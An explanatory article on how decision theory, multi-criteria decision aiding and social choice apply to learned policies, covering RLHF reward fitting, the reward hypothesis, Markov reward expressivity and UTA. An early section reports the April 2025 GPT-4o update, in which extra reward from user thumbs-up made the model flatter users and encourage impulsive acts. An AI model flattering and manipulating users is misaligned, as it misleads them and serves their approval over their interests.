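# Analysing learned policies with decision theory, multi-criteria decision aiding and social choice

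## Policies, stakeholders and preferences: the concepts needed

A learned policy is a rule, produced by training, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. It may control a robot, rank the posts in a feed or generate a chatbot's replies. When people with a stake in the system's behaviour want different things, the policy determines how far each person's preferences are met, even if nobody decided how much weight each person should have.

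Three older bodies of theory deal with parts of this problem. Decision theory is the study of rational choice by a single agent, usually under uncertainty, including when a person's preferences can be expressed as numbers that a machine can maximise. Multi-criteria decision aiding, which developed alongside operations research, helps a decision maker weigh criteria that have no common unit, such as cost and safety. Social choice theory is the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, with voting as its standard example.

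### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive acts. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company trains a model by scoring its responses with several reward signals, such as whether they are correct, safe and liked by users, and that the relative weights of these signals shape the model's behaviour. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes in the update had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

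Before the launch, a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it, but some expert testers reported that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users and later called this the wrong decision.

Users also disagreed among themselves. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported 500 million weekly users and acknowledged that "a single default can't capture every preference". OpenAI later removed GPT-4o around the release of GPT-5, then restored it after some paying subscribers said they preferred its warmth. When OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire the model on 13 February 2026, only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Fortune (2026) estimated that this could be about 100,000 people, and some of them complained that the newer model's guardrails discouraged the kind of relationship they had formed with the old one.

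OpenAI responded in part by letting users choose a tone and adjust the chatbot's warmth. Personal settings reduce the conflict, since people who want different styles no longer have to share one, but they cannot remove it, because people also care about what a chatbot tells others. *Aggregation*, a Stanford textbook chapter on combining preferences, calls such preferences "nosy". An example is the wish that strangers should not receive bomb-building instructions.

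Training on human reactions usually follows a recipe with the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, and Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, both set out. Annotators, the people who supply the judgements, see a prompt with two candidate responses and pick the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, a function r that gives every response a score, so that the scores predict the picks. The usual link between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, which makes the chance of preferring response y to response y′ a logistic function of the difference in score:

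P(y ≻ y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y′))))

Two options with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring option's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. The fitting procedure selects the scores that make the recorded comparisons most probable. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to raise its average score minus a penalty for departing from the model's starting behaviour. The weaker the penalty, the more a small difference in score changes what the policy does.

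The formula does not include who made each comparison. Suppose there are only two responses to score and 60% of the comparisons favour y. The best-fitting score for y is then higher than the other response's by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points. This difference is the same whether every annotator picks y six times in ten or 60% of annotators always pick y and 40% never do. Halpern and colleagues describe the underlying assumption as treating annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a common truth. When people want different things, fitting the reward model already amounts to combining their preferences.

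### Policies, returns and occupancy

A policy's effects on people can be described without referring to how it was trained. The standard description is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action in each state leads to each possible next state, and a reward function R(s, a) that assigns a number to taking action a in state s. For a chatbot, the state can be the conversation so far and the action the next response. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of taking action a in state s.

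*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) adapts this model to several people. The states, actions and transitions are the same for everyone, but each person i has a separate reward function Rᵢ. These people are the stakeholders, the individuals or groups whose preferences over the policy's behaviour are to count. Deciding whom to include comes before any mathematics. Conitzer and colleagues start from everyone the system affects, and note that small children and animals would need someone to represent them. Annotators are at best a sample of that population.

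The return Jᵢ(π) is the expected reward over time that policy π earns for stakeholder i. The average version is the long-run mean reward per step. The discounted version gives more weight to early steps. A reward t steps ahead has weight (1 − γ)γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is below 1, and the weights add up to one. The policy's return vector, (J₁(π), …, Jₙ(π)), lists the returns for all stakeholders.

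Returns have a simple structure, which comes into view through the occupancy measure d(s, a). This is the share of time steps, with the same weights, at which the system is in state s and takes action a. At any one step, stakeholder i's expected reward is the probability of each state-action pair times Rᵢ(s, a), summed over all pairs. Now average over the steps. The reward Rᵢ(s, a) is the same at every step, so it comes out of the average, and the factor that remains is the share of time d(s, a). Hence

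Jᵢ(π) = Σ d(s, a) · Rᵢ(s, a), summed over all pairs (s, a),

which is the dot product of occupancy and reward.

For example, suppose a chatbot comments on business plans. Six in ten plans are sound and the rest are flawed, whatever the chatbot replies. Mara wants encouragement and gets a reward of 1 whenever the chatbot praises a plan. Jon wants accuracy and gets a reward of 1 whenever it praises a sound plan or criticises a flawed one.

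| Plan and reply | Share of time, lenient policy | Share of time, strict policy | Mara's reward | Jon's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, praise | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Sound, criticism | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Flawed, praise | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Flawed, criticism | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |

Multiplying down the columns gives return vectors of (0.8, 0.6) for the lenient policy and (0.5, 0.9) for the strict policy, with Mara's return first. We can also recover each policy from the shares. Under the lenient policy, flawed plans take up 0.4 of the time and praise for them takes up 0.3, so the policy praises a flawed plan with probability 0.3/0.4 = 0.75.

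Because the formula is linear, an occupancy measure halfway between these two has returns halfway between theirs, (0.65, 0.75). There is always a policy that achieves such a blend. Alamdari and colleagues use the fact that the achievable occupancy measures form a polytope, a region with flat sides. Its boundaries are linear constraints. In the average version, these require that shares are not negative, that they sum to one, and that the system enters each state as often as it leaves it. Choosing a policy means choosing a point in this region, and every stakeholder's return is a linear function of that point.

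### Preference, utility and comparison between people

A preference relation specifies, for each pair of options x and y, whether a person finds x at least as good as y. If x is at least as good as y but not the reverse, the person strictly prefers x; if both hold, the person is indifferent. The relation is a ranking with possible ties when at least one direction holds for every pair and the relation is transitive (x at least as good as y, and y as z, implies x as z). People do not always have such rankings. Słowiński (2023), in *Multiple Criteria Decision Aiding by Constructive Preference Learning*, objects that giving each option a single utility number rules out incomparability, where a person can judge neither option at least as good as the other.

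A utility function assigns numbers to options so that better options get higher numbers. It is ordinal if only the order of the numbers matters, so 3, 2, 1 and 100, 2, 1 describe the same preferences. It is cardinal if the sizes of the differences matter too. We can then only shift the zero point and rescale by a positive factor, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. Reward functions are cardinal, and the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem states when a person's preferences over gambles can be represented by a cardinal utility function.

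Behaviour is an imperfect guide to either kind. *Aggregation* gives the example of a smart pantry that detects someone eating Doritos whenever they are on offer and infers a preference for them, although the person would rather eat something healthier. A thumbs-up for a flattering reply may also misrepresent what the user prefers.

One option dominates another if it is at least as good for every stakeholder and better for at least one, and an option is Pareto-optimal if no available alternative dominates it. Neither of the policies for Mara and Jon is Pareto-optimal. Both criticise sound plans a tenth of the time, and praising every sound plan would raise both returns by 0.1. Mara's and Jon's interests conflict only over flawed plans. If the chatbot praises all sound plans and a fraction p of the flawed ones, Mara's return is 0.6 + 0.4p and Jon's is 1 − 0.4p. Every value of p gives a Pareto-optimal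 policy, from praising only sound plans (p = 0) to praising every plan (p = 1), so Pareto-optimality cannot settle how often the chatbot should praise flawed plans.

The simplest welfare function adds up the returns, but its result depends on the scale of each person's rewards. Here the sum is 1.6 for every p. Doubling Mara's rewards makes the sum highest at p = 1, where every flawed plan gets praise, while doubling Jon's makes it highest at p = 0. Neither change alters what Mara or Jon prefers, so observing their choices could not reveal which scale is correct. Alamdari and colleagues therefore favour methods that give the same result whatever the scale of anyone's rewards, and they cite the long-standing scepticism of economists and philosophers about comparing utility between people.

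Lehtinen's *A welfarist critique of social choice theory* challenges this scepticism, arguing that interpersonal comparisons of welfare are legitimate in judging voting rules. People make such comparisons with some confidence in ordinary life, for example when they judge that a broken leg is worse for one person than a missed bus is for another. Learned policies raise a more practical problem, because the training data rarely show how to weigh one person's welfare against another's, yet a developer who sums rewards has already chosen a weighting.

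### Voters, criteria and states of the world

The table for Mara and Jon has a form that recurs in all three theories. There is a set of options, several columns that each contain a separate evaluation of those options, and a need for one overall verdict.

| | Social choice | Multi-criteria decision aiding | Decision under risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options | Candidates | Actions | Acts |
| What judges them | Voters | Criteria | States of the world |
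| Overall verdict | Collective preference | Decision maker's overall preference | Preference between risky acts |

Bouyssou, Marchant and Perny, in *Social Choice Theory and Multicriteria Decision Aiding*, note that one can move between the first two columns by swapping the words. Słowiński illustrates all three columns with matching numbers. Two voters place options x, y and z at ranks (3, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 3). The same figures can be the time and cost of three actions, where less is better. In the version with risk, the figures are each act's chances of exceeding a small gain and a larger one: (0.7, 0.6) for x, (1.0, 0.5) for y and (0.8, 0.4) for z. In every version y dominates z, but neither x nor y dominates the other. In Słowiński's view, dominance is the only objective information in such a table, and anything further has to come from somebody's preferences.

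Because the problems share a form, results from one field can be used in another. In social choice, a dictator is a voter whose strict preference always becomes the group's. *Qualitative Models for Decision Under Uncertainty without the Commensurability Assumption* (2013) contains the same notion for risky acts, called a decisive state. If one act has the better outcome in that state, it is the better act overall. *Global Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives, State-Salient Decision Rules* (2025) takes a voting rule in the tradition of Condorcet, who held that a candidate who beats every other by majority should win, and applies it to states of nature in place of voters.

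Problems in social choice also arise in multi-criteria decision aiding. For example, majorities of voters can prefer x to y, y to z and z to x. Nurmi and Meskanen (2000), in *Voting paradoxes and MCDM*, apply this to criteria and conclude that the notion of a best option can be essentially arbitrary if we know only how each criterion orders the options.

The likeness between voters and criteria is formal, and it fails in several ways that matter for policies. Voters normally count equally, and a rule that ignores their names is fair, whereas criteria may differ in importance. A decision maker who cares little about fuel consumption can give it a small weight without wronging anyone. Tsoukiàs, in *Multiple Criteria Decision Analysis*, adds that there may be any number of voters, while an analyst works with a few coherent criteria.

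Bouyssou and colleagues see a different break in the symmetry between criteria and voters. When the criteria belong to one decision maker, that person already has some overall preferences, and an analyst can ask about them, for example whether the person would pay 200 euros more to arrive an hour earlier. The answers fix the trade-off. A group of voters has no such decision maker to ask. Mara knows how much praise is worth to her and Jon knows how much accuracy is worth to him, but neither is an authority on how to trade one off against the other.

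States of the world differ again, because only one of them occurs. Someone who accepts a loss in one state for a gain in another faces both possibilities themselves. But when a policy makes Jon worse off and Mara better off, nobody is compensated for Jon's loss.

Finally, voters have interests and may misreport their preferences to get a better result under the rule in use. A criterion such as price may be inaccurate, but its values do not change in response to the rule. Bouyssou and colleagues describe an election among four candidates with a run-off between the top two. Ten voters rank them b, a, c, d; six rank them c, a, d, b; and five rank them a, d, b, c. If all vote sincerely, b meets c in the run-off and wins by 15 votes to 6. If the six supporters of c vote for a from the start, a wins outright with 11 of the 21 votes, a result those six prefer to a victory for b.

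The distinction between a criterion and a voter can be unclear. OpenAI used its thumbs-up signal in training as one of several weighted criteria, but the signal came from people with their own interests. Choosing its weight therefore also meant deciding how much their approval should count relative to the other criteria.

### Three policies and three stakeholders

Suppose a developer has trained three candidate policies, A, B and C, and has calculated the return of each under three stakeholders' reward functions.

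| Policy | Stakeholder 1 | Stakeholder 2 | Stakeholder 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 8 | 6 |

Each row is a return vector. The numbers within a column are cardinal, so stakeholder 1 gains six times as much in moving from B to A as in moving from C to B. The table does not show whether a point for stakeholder 1 is worth as much as a point for stakeholder 3. From best to worst, stakeholder 1 ranks the policies A, B, C; stakeholder 2 ranks them C, A, B; and stakeholder 3 ranks them C, B, A.

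## When a reward function can represent one stakeholder's preferences

Stakeholder 1's returns of 10, 4 and 3 from policies A, B and C contain more information than the ranking alone, and that extra information needs to be justified. A reward function contains even more, because it assigns a number to every action in every state. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a numerical signal. Most reinforcement learning, including RLHF, relies on this assumption. Researchers have since worked out which conditions a person's preferences must satisfy for the hypothesis to be true.

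### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern studied preferences over lotteries, which yield each of several outcomes with a known probability. A developer who randomly chooses which policy to launch creates such a lottery. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem has four axioms, which are conditions on the preference relation.

| Axiom | Condition | Example with stakeholder 1 |
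|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent | She can compare B with an even chance of A or C |
| Transitivity | If L is at least as good as M, and M as N, then L is at least as good as N | She prefers A to B and B to C, so she prefers A to C |
| Independence | Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged | She prefers A to B, so she prefers "heads A, tails C" to "heads B, tails C", however biased the coin |
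| Continuity | If L is at least as good as M, and M as N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M | She is indifferent between B and a lottery with a 1/7 chance of A and a 6/7 chance of C |

A person's preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when the person ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function u. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) shows how to build one. The best outcome gets a utility of 1, the worst gets 0, and every other outcome gets its break-even probability. For stakeholder 1, this gives u(A) = 1, u(B) = 1/7 and u(C) = 0.

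The function is unique up to a positive affine transformation, so any other utility function for the same preferences has the form a·u + b with a > 0. Choosing a = 7 and b = 3 returns the original values 10, 4 and 3. The step from B to A is six times the step from C to B on every such scale, but the theorem provides no way to compare her gains with stakeholder 3's.

### From whole histories to single steps

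We can apply the theorem to histories, the sequences of states and actions that a policy produces, but it then treats two histories as separate outcomes even if they differ only in the last step. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) note in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that a reward always exists in a trivial sense, because we can define the reward for a step as the utility it adds to the history so far. That reward depends on the whole history, and with ten possible steps at each moment, there are 10²⁰ histories of twenty steps. Developers usually want a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state and action.

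Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh get most of the way with one more axiom, memorylessness. A person who compares two futures starting from the same state must be able to ignore how the system got there. Write t·τ for a step t followed by a future τ. Under memorylessness, the person ranks lotteries over futures in the same way whether or not t comes first. So u(τ) and u(t·τ) are two utility functions for the same preferences, and by the uniqueness result one must be a positive affine function of the other:

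u(t·τ) = r(t) + m(t)·u(τ), with m(t) > 0.

Each step therefore has a reward r(t) and a multiplier m(t) on the whole future return. The multiplier can express risk aversion, for example. Suppose a stakeholder values a total of x points at 1 − 2⁻ˣ, so that each further point adds half as much as the one before. Let u be the utility of the later steps alone. If the first step earns one point, the total utility is ½ + ½u, so the future counts half as much. If it loses one point, the total utility is −1 + 2u, and the future counts twice as much.

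The ordinary sum of rewards is the special case in which every multiplier equals 1. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh show that representing preferences with this sum requires a stronger axiom, called additivity. Under additivity, changing the past must not reverse a comparison between lotteries, even when the futures in question make up only part of each lottery.

Bowling and colleagues use a single axiom that also covers discounting, which they name temporal γ-indifference. For any step t and any two lotteries F and G over futures, the person must be indifferent between these two mixtures:

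1/(1+γ(t)) · (t·F) + γ(t)/(1+γ(t)) · G ∼ 1/(1+γ(t)) · (t·G) + γ(t)/(1+γ(t)) · F

Putting t first multiplies the difference in utility between F and G by γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1. Suppose F has a utility of 10, G has a utility of 4, and t has a reward of 1 and a γ of 0.5. Then t·F is worth 6 and t·G is worth 3, so the difference falls from 6 to 3. A mixture with weight 2/3 on t·F and 1/3 on G is worth 16/3, as is a mixture with weight 2/3 on t·G and 1/3 on F. When γ(t) is 1, the weights are equal, so if a fair coin decides between F and G, the person does not mind which of them t delays.

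Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward and a discount γ(t) for each step can represent preferences if and only if those preferences satisfy these five axioms. The discounted returns in the previous section add the restriction that γ is the same at every step, so every step must shrink later differences by the same factor.

### Wanting different actions in two states

Lena's news app shows her one story each morning and one each evening. For each slot, the policy picks a domestic story (D) or a foreign one (F). Lena wants one of each every day, in either order, so she ranks the policies DF and FD above DD and FF.

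Morning and evening each take up half the time, whatever the app shows. Since a return is the dot product of occupancy and reward,

J(DF) + J(FD) = ½[R(morning, D) + R(evening, F)] + ½[R(morning, F) + R(evening, D)]

J(DD) + J(FF) = ½[R(morning, D) + R(evening, D)] + ½[R(morning, F) + R(evening, F)]

The same four rewards appear on both lines, so the two totals are equal. If DF and FD each had a higher return than DD and FF, the first total would be larger. No Markov reward can therefore represent Lena's ranking. The example comes from *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021).

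Lena's preferences satisfy all four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, because a utility of 1 for a varied day and 0 for a repetitive one represents them. They break memorylessness, because in the evening she wants a foreign story only if the morning's was domestic. Her preferences also depend on more than occupancy. A policy that picks a domestic or foreign story at random in each slot spends a quarter of the time on each combination of slot and story, and so does a policy that picks at random in the morning and shows the other kind in the evening. Lena gets a varied day every day with the second policy, but on only half the days with the first.

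Such failures also occur outside contrived cases. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and checked whether any Markov reward ranked the acceptable policies above all others. In nearly every setting, some sets had no such reward, and the number of these sets grew as the acceptable policies became less alike.

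The difficulty disappears if the reward only has to make the best policy optimal. A developer can make any deterministic policy optimal by rewarding the actions it takes and penalising all others. Skalse and Abate (2024) argue in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that this standard is too weak, because training in a complex environment rarely finds the optimal policy, so the reward must also rank the policies that training might produce instead. In Lena's case, any reward that makes DF strictly best puts FD last, although she likes the two equally.

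### Giving up continuity or completeness

Some stakeholders would refuse any increase in the risk of a disaster, however large the benefit. Their preferences violate continuity, since they consider no mixture of the disaster and a good outcome exactly as good as a mediocre but safe one. Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that the other three axioms still yield expected utilities, but as lists of numbers that we compare lexicographically, using later entries only to break ties in earlier ones.

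*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) extends this result to Markov decision processes. Its "Safety First" axiom describes one outcome so bad that any chance of it makes a lottery worse than every lottery without it. Two numbers then suffice to represent the preferences. The first is minus the probability of that outcome, and the second is an ordinary expected utility. If the preferences are also memoryless, each step has a vector reward, and a matrix replaces the multiplier.

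If later rewards carry less weight than earlier ones, such a process has a policy that is optimal from every starting state without randomising or remembering the past, as with ordinary rewards. This does not hold for constrained processes, where the developer maximises one return subject to a limit on another. Suppose the limit on expected harm is 0.5. Option X has benefit 1 and harm 0, and option Y has benefit 3 and harm 1, so X is preferred because Y exceeds the limit. Now mix each evenly with an option that has no benefit or harm. The mixture with Y has harm 0.5, which is within the limit, and benefit 1.5, compared with 0.5 for the mixture with X. The preference reverses, which also violates independence.

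A single reward with a large penalty can reproduce a lexicographic goal's ranking of a fixed list of policies. Suppose one policy causes a disaster in 1.0 of every million conversations and another in 1.1, but the second earns one point more per conversation. A penalty above 10 million points per disaster ranks the safer policy first. Smaller differences in risk need larger penalties, and across all possible policies the differences can be arbitrarily small, so no finite penalty works for every pair. However, two policies rarely carry exactly the same risk, so the second entry of a lexicographic goal would seldom matter. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that goals with no trade-offs at all may be uncommon in practice.

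Completeness fails when a person cannot compare two options, which is different from finding them equally good. Bowling and colleagues mention the philosopher Ruth Chang's discussion of virtues such as justice and mercy, and a 1962 paper by the economist Robert Aumann that develops utility theory without the completeness axiom. A natural way to represent such preferences is with a set of utility functions, where the person prefers one option to another only if every function ranks it higher. Suppose Jon is torn between two reward functions. Policy P has returns of 5 and 6 under them, Q has 6 and 5, and R has 3 and 4. Jon prefers both P and Q to R, but he cannot rank P against Q.

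Standard training needs a single number as the reward, so a fitted reward model will score option P above option Q, or Q above P, even if no stakeholder ever ranked one above the other.

### Requirements of rationality or modelling conveniences

Traditional decision theory treats the four axioms as part of what it means to be rational. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) instead compares them to the rules of a logic, which one may adopt or reject and which determine what a formal language of goals can express. Some of the axioms are easier to defend as requirements of rationality than others.

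Of the conditions that preferences must meet for a reward function to represent them, transitivity is the easiest to justify. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a little for each swap and end up with the option they started with, but less money. People's judgements can still violate transitivity when differences are too small to notice. A user may notice no difference between each version of a chatbot and a slightly chattier one, yet clearly prefer the first version to the twentieth. This seems to reflect a limit of perception, and the user's underlying goal may still be transitive.

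Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh argue for independence by imagining that someone has already tossed the coin but not revealed the result. If it came up tails, both lotteries give the same thing, so the choice makes no difference. If it came up heads, the person gets the option they prefer. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, doubts that preferences over completed histories should satisfy the axiom, because people often judge what happened in light of what might have happened. A stakeholder may be indifferent about which of two equally needy patients gets the only bed, yet prefer a coin toss to giving it directly to either. Defenders can answer that "gets the bed after a fair toss" is a different outcome from "gets the bed". That saves the axiom, but if we may redescribe outcomes whenever a choice looks inconsistent,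 no choice could count against it.

Everyday behaviour supports continuity, since most people accept a tiny risk of death to drive to the cinema. But a stakeholder need not want a machine to follow the same rule, and the lexicographic results show that planning works without continuity. The usual argument for completeness is that a policy must do something in every situation. This gives the developer a good reason to decide what the policy does, but it does not show that the stakeholder has a preference.

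Memorylessness looks like the assumption made most for convenience. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh justify it by arguing that if the present state contains everything relevant to predicting the future, it should also contain everything relevant to comparing futures. Lena is a counterexample, because the morning's story may not affect what will be available in the evening but still matters to her when she compares the options.

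Psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky have documented many ways human choices depart from the von Neumann-Morgenstern model. Bowling and colleagues reply that a goal is distinct from the behaviour of the people who pursue it. This reply works for a designer who writes down a considered goal, but it is less convincing in RLHF, where developers infer the goal from people's choices and any inconsistencies in those choices go into the training data.

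### Enlarging the state

The usual answer to Lena's case is that the modeller chose the wrong states. With two states, "after a domestic story" and "after a foreign story", a reward of 1 for showing the other kind represents her preferences exactly. Adding the running total of points to the state likewise lets a reward function represent the preferences of people whose attitude to risk depends on how much they have already gained. Pitis expands the state in a similar way when stakeholders discount the future at different rates.

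Each yes-or-no fact added to the state can double the number of states, so remembering twenty earlier yes-or-no choices can multiply it by about a million. The learner then sees each state less often and needs more data. For this reason, Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards depending on the full history are a reasonable target for learning. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives axioms for preferences that depend on the full history, as a foundation for reducing the state afterwards. Choosing which parts of the history to keep remains difficult because it depends on the preferences that the analyst is trying to discover.

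A chatbot's state can contain the whole conversation, so a reward function can represent a preference for variety within that conversation, but it can fail to represent preferences that span several conversations. Suppose supporters of two parties ask for help with a campaign letter in separate conversations, and a stakeholder wants the chatbot either to help both or to refuse both. The arithmetic is the same as for Lena, with "same" and "different" exchanged, so no reward for individual conversations ranks both even-handed policies above both partisan ones. A longer memory of one conversation does not help, because it does not include the other person's request.

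Another solution is to use several rewards. Lena's app could have one reward for domestic stories and another for foreign ones. DF and FD both have the return vector (½, ½), while DD has (1, 0) and FF has (0, 1), so requiring at least ½ on each reward selects the two policies she likes. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proves that every non-degenerate set of deterministic policies has a vector of Markov rewards that characterises it. The restriction to deterministic policies matters because the policy that picks at random in each slot also has the return vector (½, ½).

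Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 ways of specifying an objective and concluded that none is both dominantly expressive and straightforward to optimise. They also observed that many methods for learning rewards from human judgements assume a Markov reward, and adapting those methods to richer objectives is an open problem.

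### What preference data can test

An analyst can test transitivity by asking about every pair among three options and looking for cycles. The answers must all come from one person, because majorities can cycle even when each voter is consistent. People also change their answers when a question is repeated, so the analyst should compare the rate of cycles with the rate of these changes.

Forcing a stakeholder to choose between two options hides incomplete preferences, because they must pick one even when they can't compare them. The analyst can offer a "cannot compare" button, or improve one option slightly and ask again. If Jon were indifferent between P and Q, a small improvement to P would make him choose it. If he can't compare them, raising P's returns from 5 and 6 to 5.1 and 6.1 leaves them incomparable, because Q still has the higher return under one of his reward functions.

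Testing independence requires asking the stakeholder to choose between two options, and then to choose again when each option is combined with the same chance of a third outcome. No finite set of answers can refute continuity, because a person who rejects a one-in-a-thousand risk of disaster might still accept a one-in-a-billion risk. Their refusals can only set a lower bound on how bad the disaster is for them.

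The usual RLHF comparison between two responses involves no gambles. The Bradley-Terry model infers score differences from how often people choose each response, whereas von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities come from the risks people would accept. Someone who cares very little about spelling may still pick the better-spelled response every time, which produces a large score difference even though the difference in utility is small.

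The analyst can test memorylessness by showing people the same two continuations after different openings that lead to the same state, and seeing whether their choice changes. If it doesn't, the analyst can use an algorithm from Bowling and colleagues to build the rewards and discounts from preference queries. The algorithm sorts one-step and two-step histories, then finds each break-even probability by binary search. It calculates the discount for a step t as γ(t) = u(t·t)/u(t) − 1, where u(t) is the utility of the step and u(t·t) is the utility of taking it twice. For example, a step worth 2 once and 3 when repeated has a discount of 0.5. The algorithm assumes the axioms hold, but the analyst can check them by testing whether the resulting rewards and discounts predict choices between longer histories.

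Abel and colleagues also give a direct test of whether any Markov reward fits a person's ranking of policies. The test uses each policy's occupancy measure d to turn every stated preference for policy i over policy j into a linear condition on the unknown rewards R: R·dᵢ ≥ R·dⱼ + ε. A linear-programming solver then finds the rewards within a fixed range that make the margin ε as large as possible. If the largest margin is above zero, those rewards reproduce every stated preference. Otherwise no rewards can, because some weighting of the comparisons gives the preferred and the rejected policies the same combined occupancy. The theory of linear programming guarantees that such a weighting exists. In Lena's case, DF and FD together have the same occupancy as DD and FF.

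If no reward fits all the comparisons, the cause may be a single careless answer, so the analyst should check the smallest number of comparisons that must be removed for the rest to fit. Finding a reward that fits means little if there are only a few comparisons and many state-action pairs, because some reward will then almost always fit. The finding also applies only to the environment tested. Abel and colleagues prove that a preference can have a suitable Markov reward in each of two environments even though no single reward works in both.

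## Modelling trade-offs among several criteria

Few people could answer enough questions to set a reward for every action in every state. It is easier to judge a finished policy on a few criteria and decide how much of one criterion to give up for more of another. Multi-criteria decision aiding provides models of these judgements.

Suppose Noor must choose a chatbot policy for her advice service, and each candidate has been scored from 0 to 10 for accuracy and for warmth. She can discard any policy that another one dominates, but choosing among the rest means trading accuracy against warmth. Hüllermeier and Słowiński (2024), in *Preference learning and multiple criteria decision aiding*, divide models of such preferences into functions that give each option a number, outranking relations that compare options in pairs, and sets of if-then rules. A rule might be "if accuracy is at least 7 and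 warmth at least 4, the policy is acceptable". Rules are easy to read and can represent any preferences that a value function or an outranking relation can.

### Additive value functions

An additive multi-criteria value function converts the score on each criterion into a value and adds up the results:

U(a) = u₁(g₁(a)) + … + uₙ(gₙ(a))

Here gᵢ(a) is the score of option a on criterion i, and the marginal value function uᵢ converts that score into a value. By convention, total value runs from 0, for an option with the worst score on every criterion, to 1, for one with the best score on every criterion. These functions can be curved, so raising accuracy from 2 to 4 can be worth more than raising it from 8 to 10.

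If every marginal is a straight line, the function is a weighted sum, and the ratio of two weights gives the exchange rate between their criteria. With weights of 0.6 on accuracy and 0.4 on warmth, one point of accuracy makes up for a loss of 1.5 points of warmth. The weights depend on the scales, so if the developer scored warmth out of 100 instead of 10, its weight relative to accuracy would have to fall to a tenth of its previous value to express the same preferences.

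The additive form assumes preferential independence, which means that when two options have the same scores on some criteria, those shared scores do not affect which option is better. Lena's wish for a varied day of news breaks this condition, and Noor's preferences might too. People tend to trust a warm chatbot, so she may want more warmth from a policy with an accuracy of 9 and less from one with an accuracy of 3. No marginal function for warmth can both rise and fall over the same range. With three or more criteria, preferential independence and some technical conditions guarantee that an additive function exists. With two criteria, a slightly stronger condition is needed.

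An analyst could ask Noor for her weights directly, but people find it hard to state exchange rates between unlike criteria. Psychologists have also found that people are more confident making decisions than explaining them. In 1982 Eric Jacquet-Lagrèze and Yannis Siskos published UTA, a method that infers the marginals from comparisons between a few options the person knows well, called reference options.

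UTA divides each criterion's scale at a few breakpoints and draws straight lines between them. With breakpoints at 0, 5 and 10, a score of 8 lies three-fifths of the way from 5 to 10, so its value is u(5) + 0.6·(u(10) − u(5)). The total value of any option is then a linear function of the unknown values at the breakpoints, and a linear programme can find them. *Preference Disaggregation Analysis with Criteria Selection in a Regularization Framework* (2025) describes a version that gives each reference option an overestimation error σ⁺ and an underestimation error σ⁻. Writing V(a) for U(a) − σ⁺(a) + σ⁻(a), the programme is to

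minimise the sum of σ⁺(a) + σ⁻(a) over all reference options, subject to

- V(a) − V(b) ≥ δ for a small positive δ, whenever the person prefers a to b
- V(a) = V(b) whenever the person is indifferent
- marginals that never decrease, with total value running from 0 to 1.

UTA's programme resembles Abel and colleagues' test for a Markov reward, but UTA describes a policy by a few criterion scores instead of its whole occupancy measure.

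If some function fits all the comparisons, infinitely many others usually do too. *Robust Ordinal Regression for Subsets Comparisons with Interactions* (Gilbert, Ouaguenouni and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example with four features, which a person ranks from feature 4 (best) to feature 1 (worst). Values of 1, 2, 3 and 5 for features 1 to 4 fit this ranking, and so do values of 1, 3, 4 and 5. An option with features 1 and 4 beats an option with features 2 and 3 by 6 to 5 under the first set of values, but loses by 6 to 7 under the second. If a solver returns only one of these functions, it decides the comparison for a reason unrelated to the person's preferences.

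### Robust ordinal regression

In 2008, Salvatore Greco, Vincent Mousseau and Roman Słowiński proposed robust ordinal regression, which keeps every function U that fits the person's judgements. Option a is necessarily at least as good as option b if U(a) ≥ U(b) for all of these functions, and possibly at least as good if this holds for at least one.

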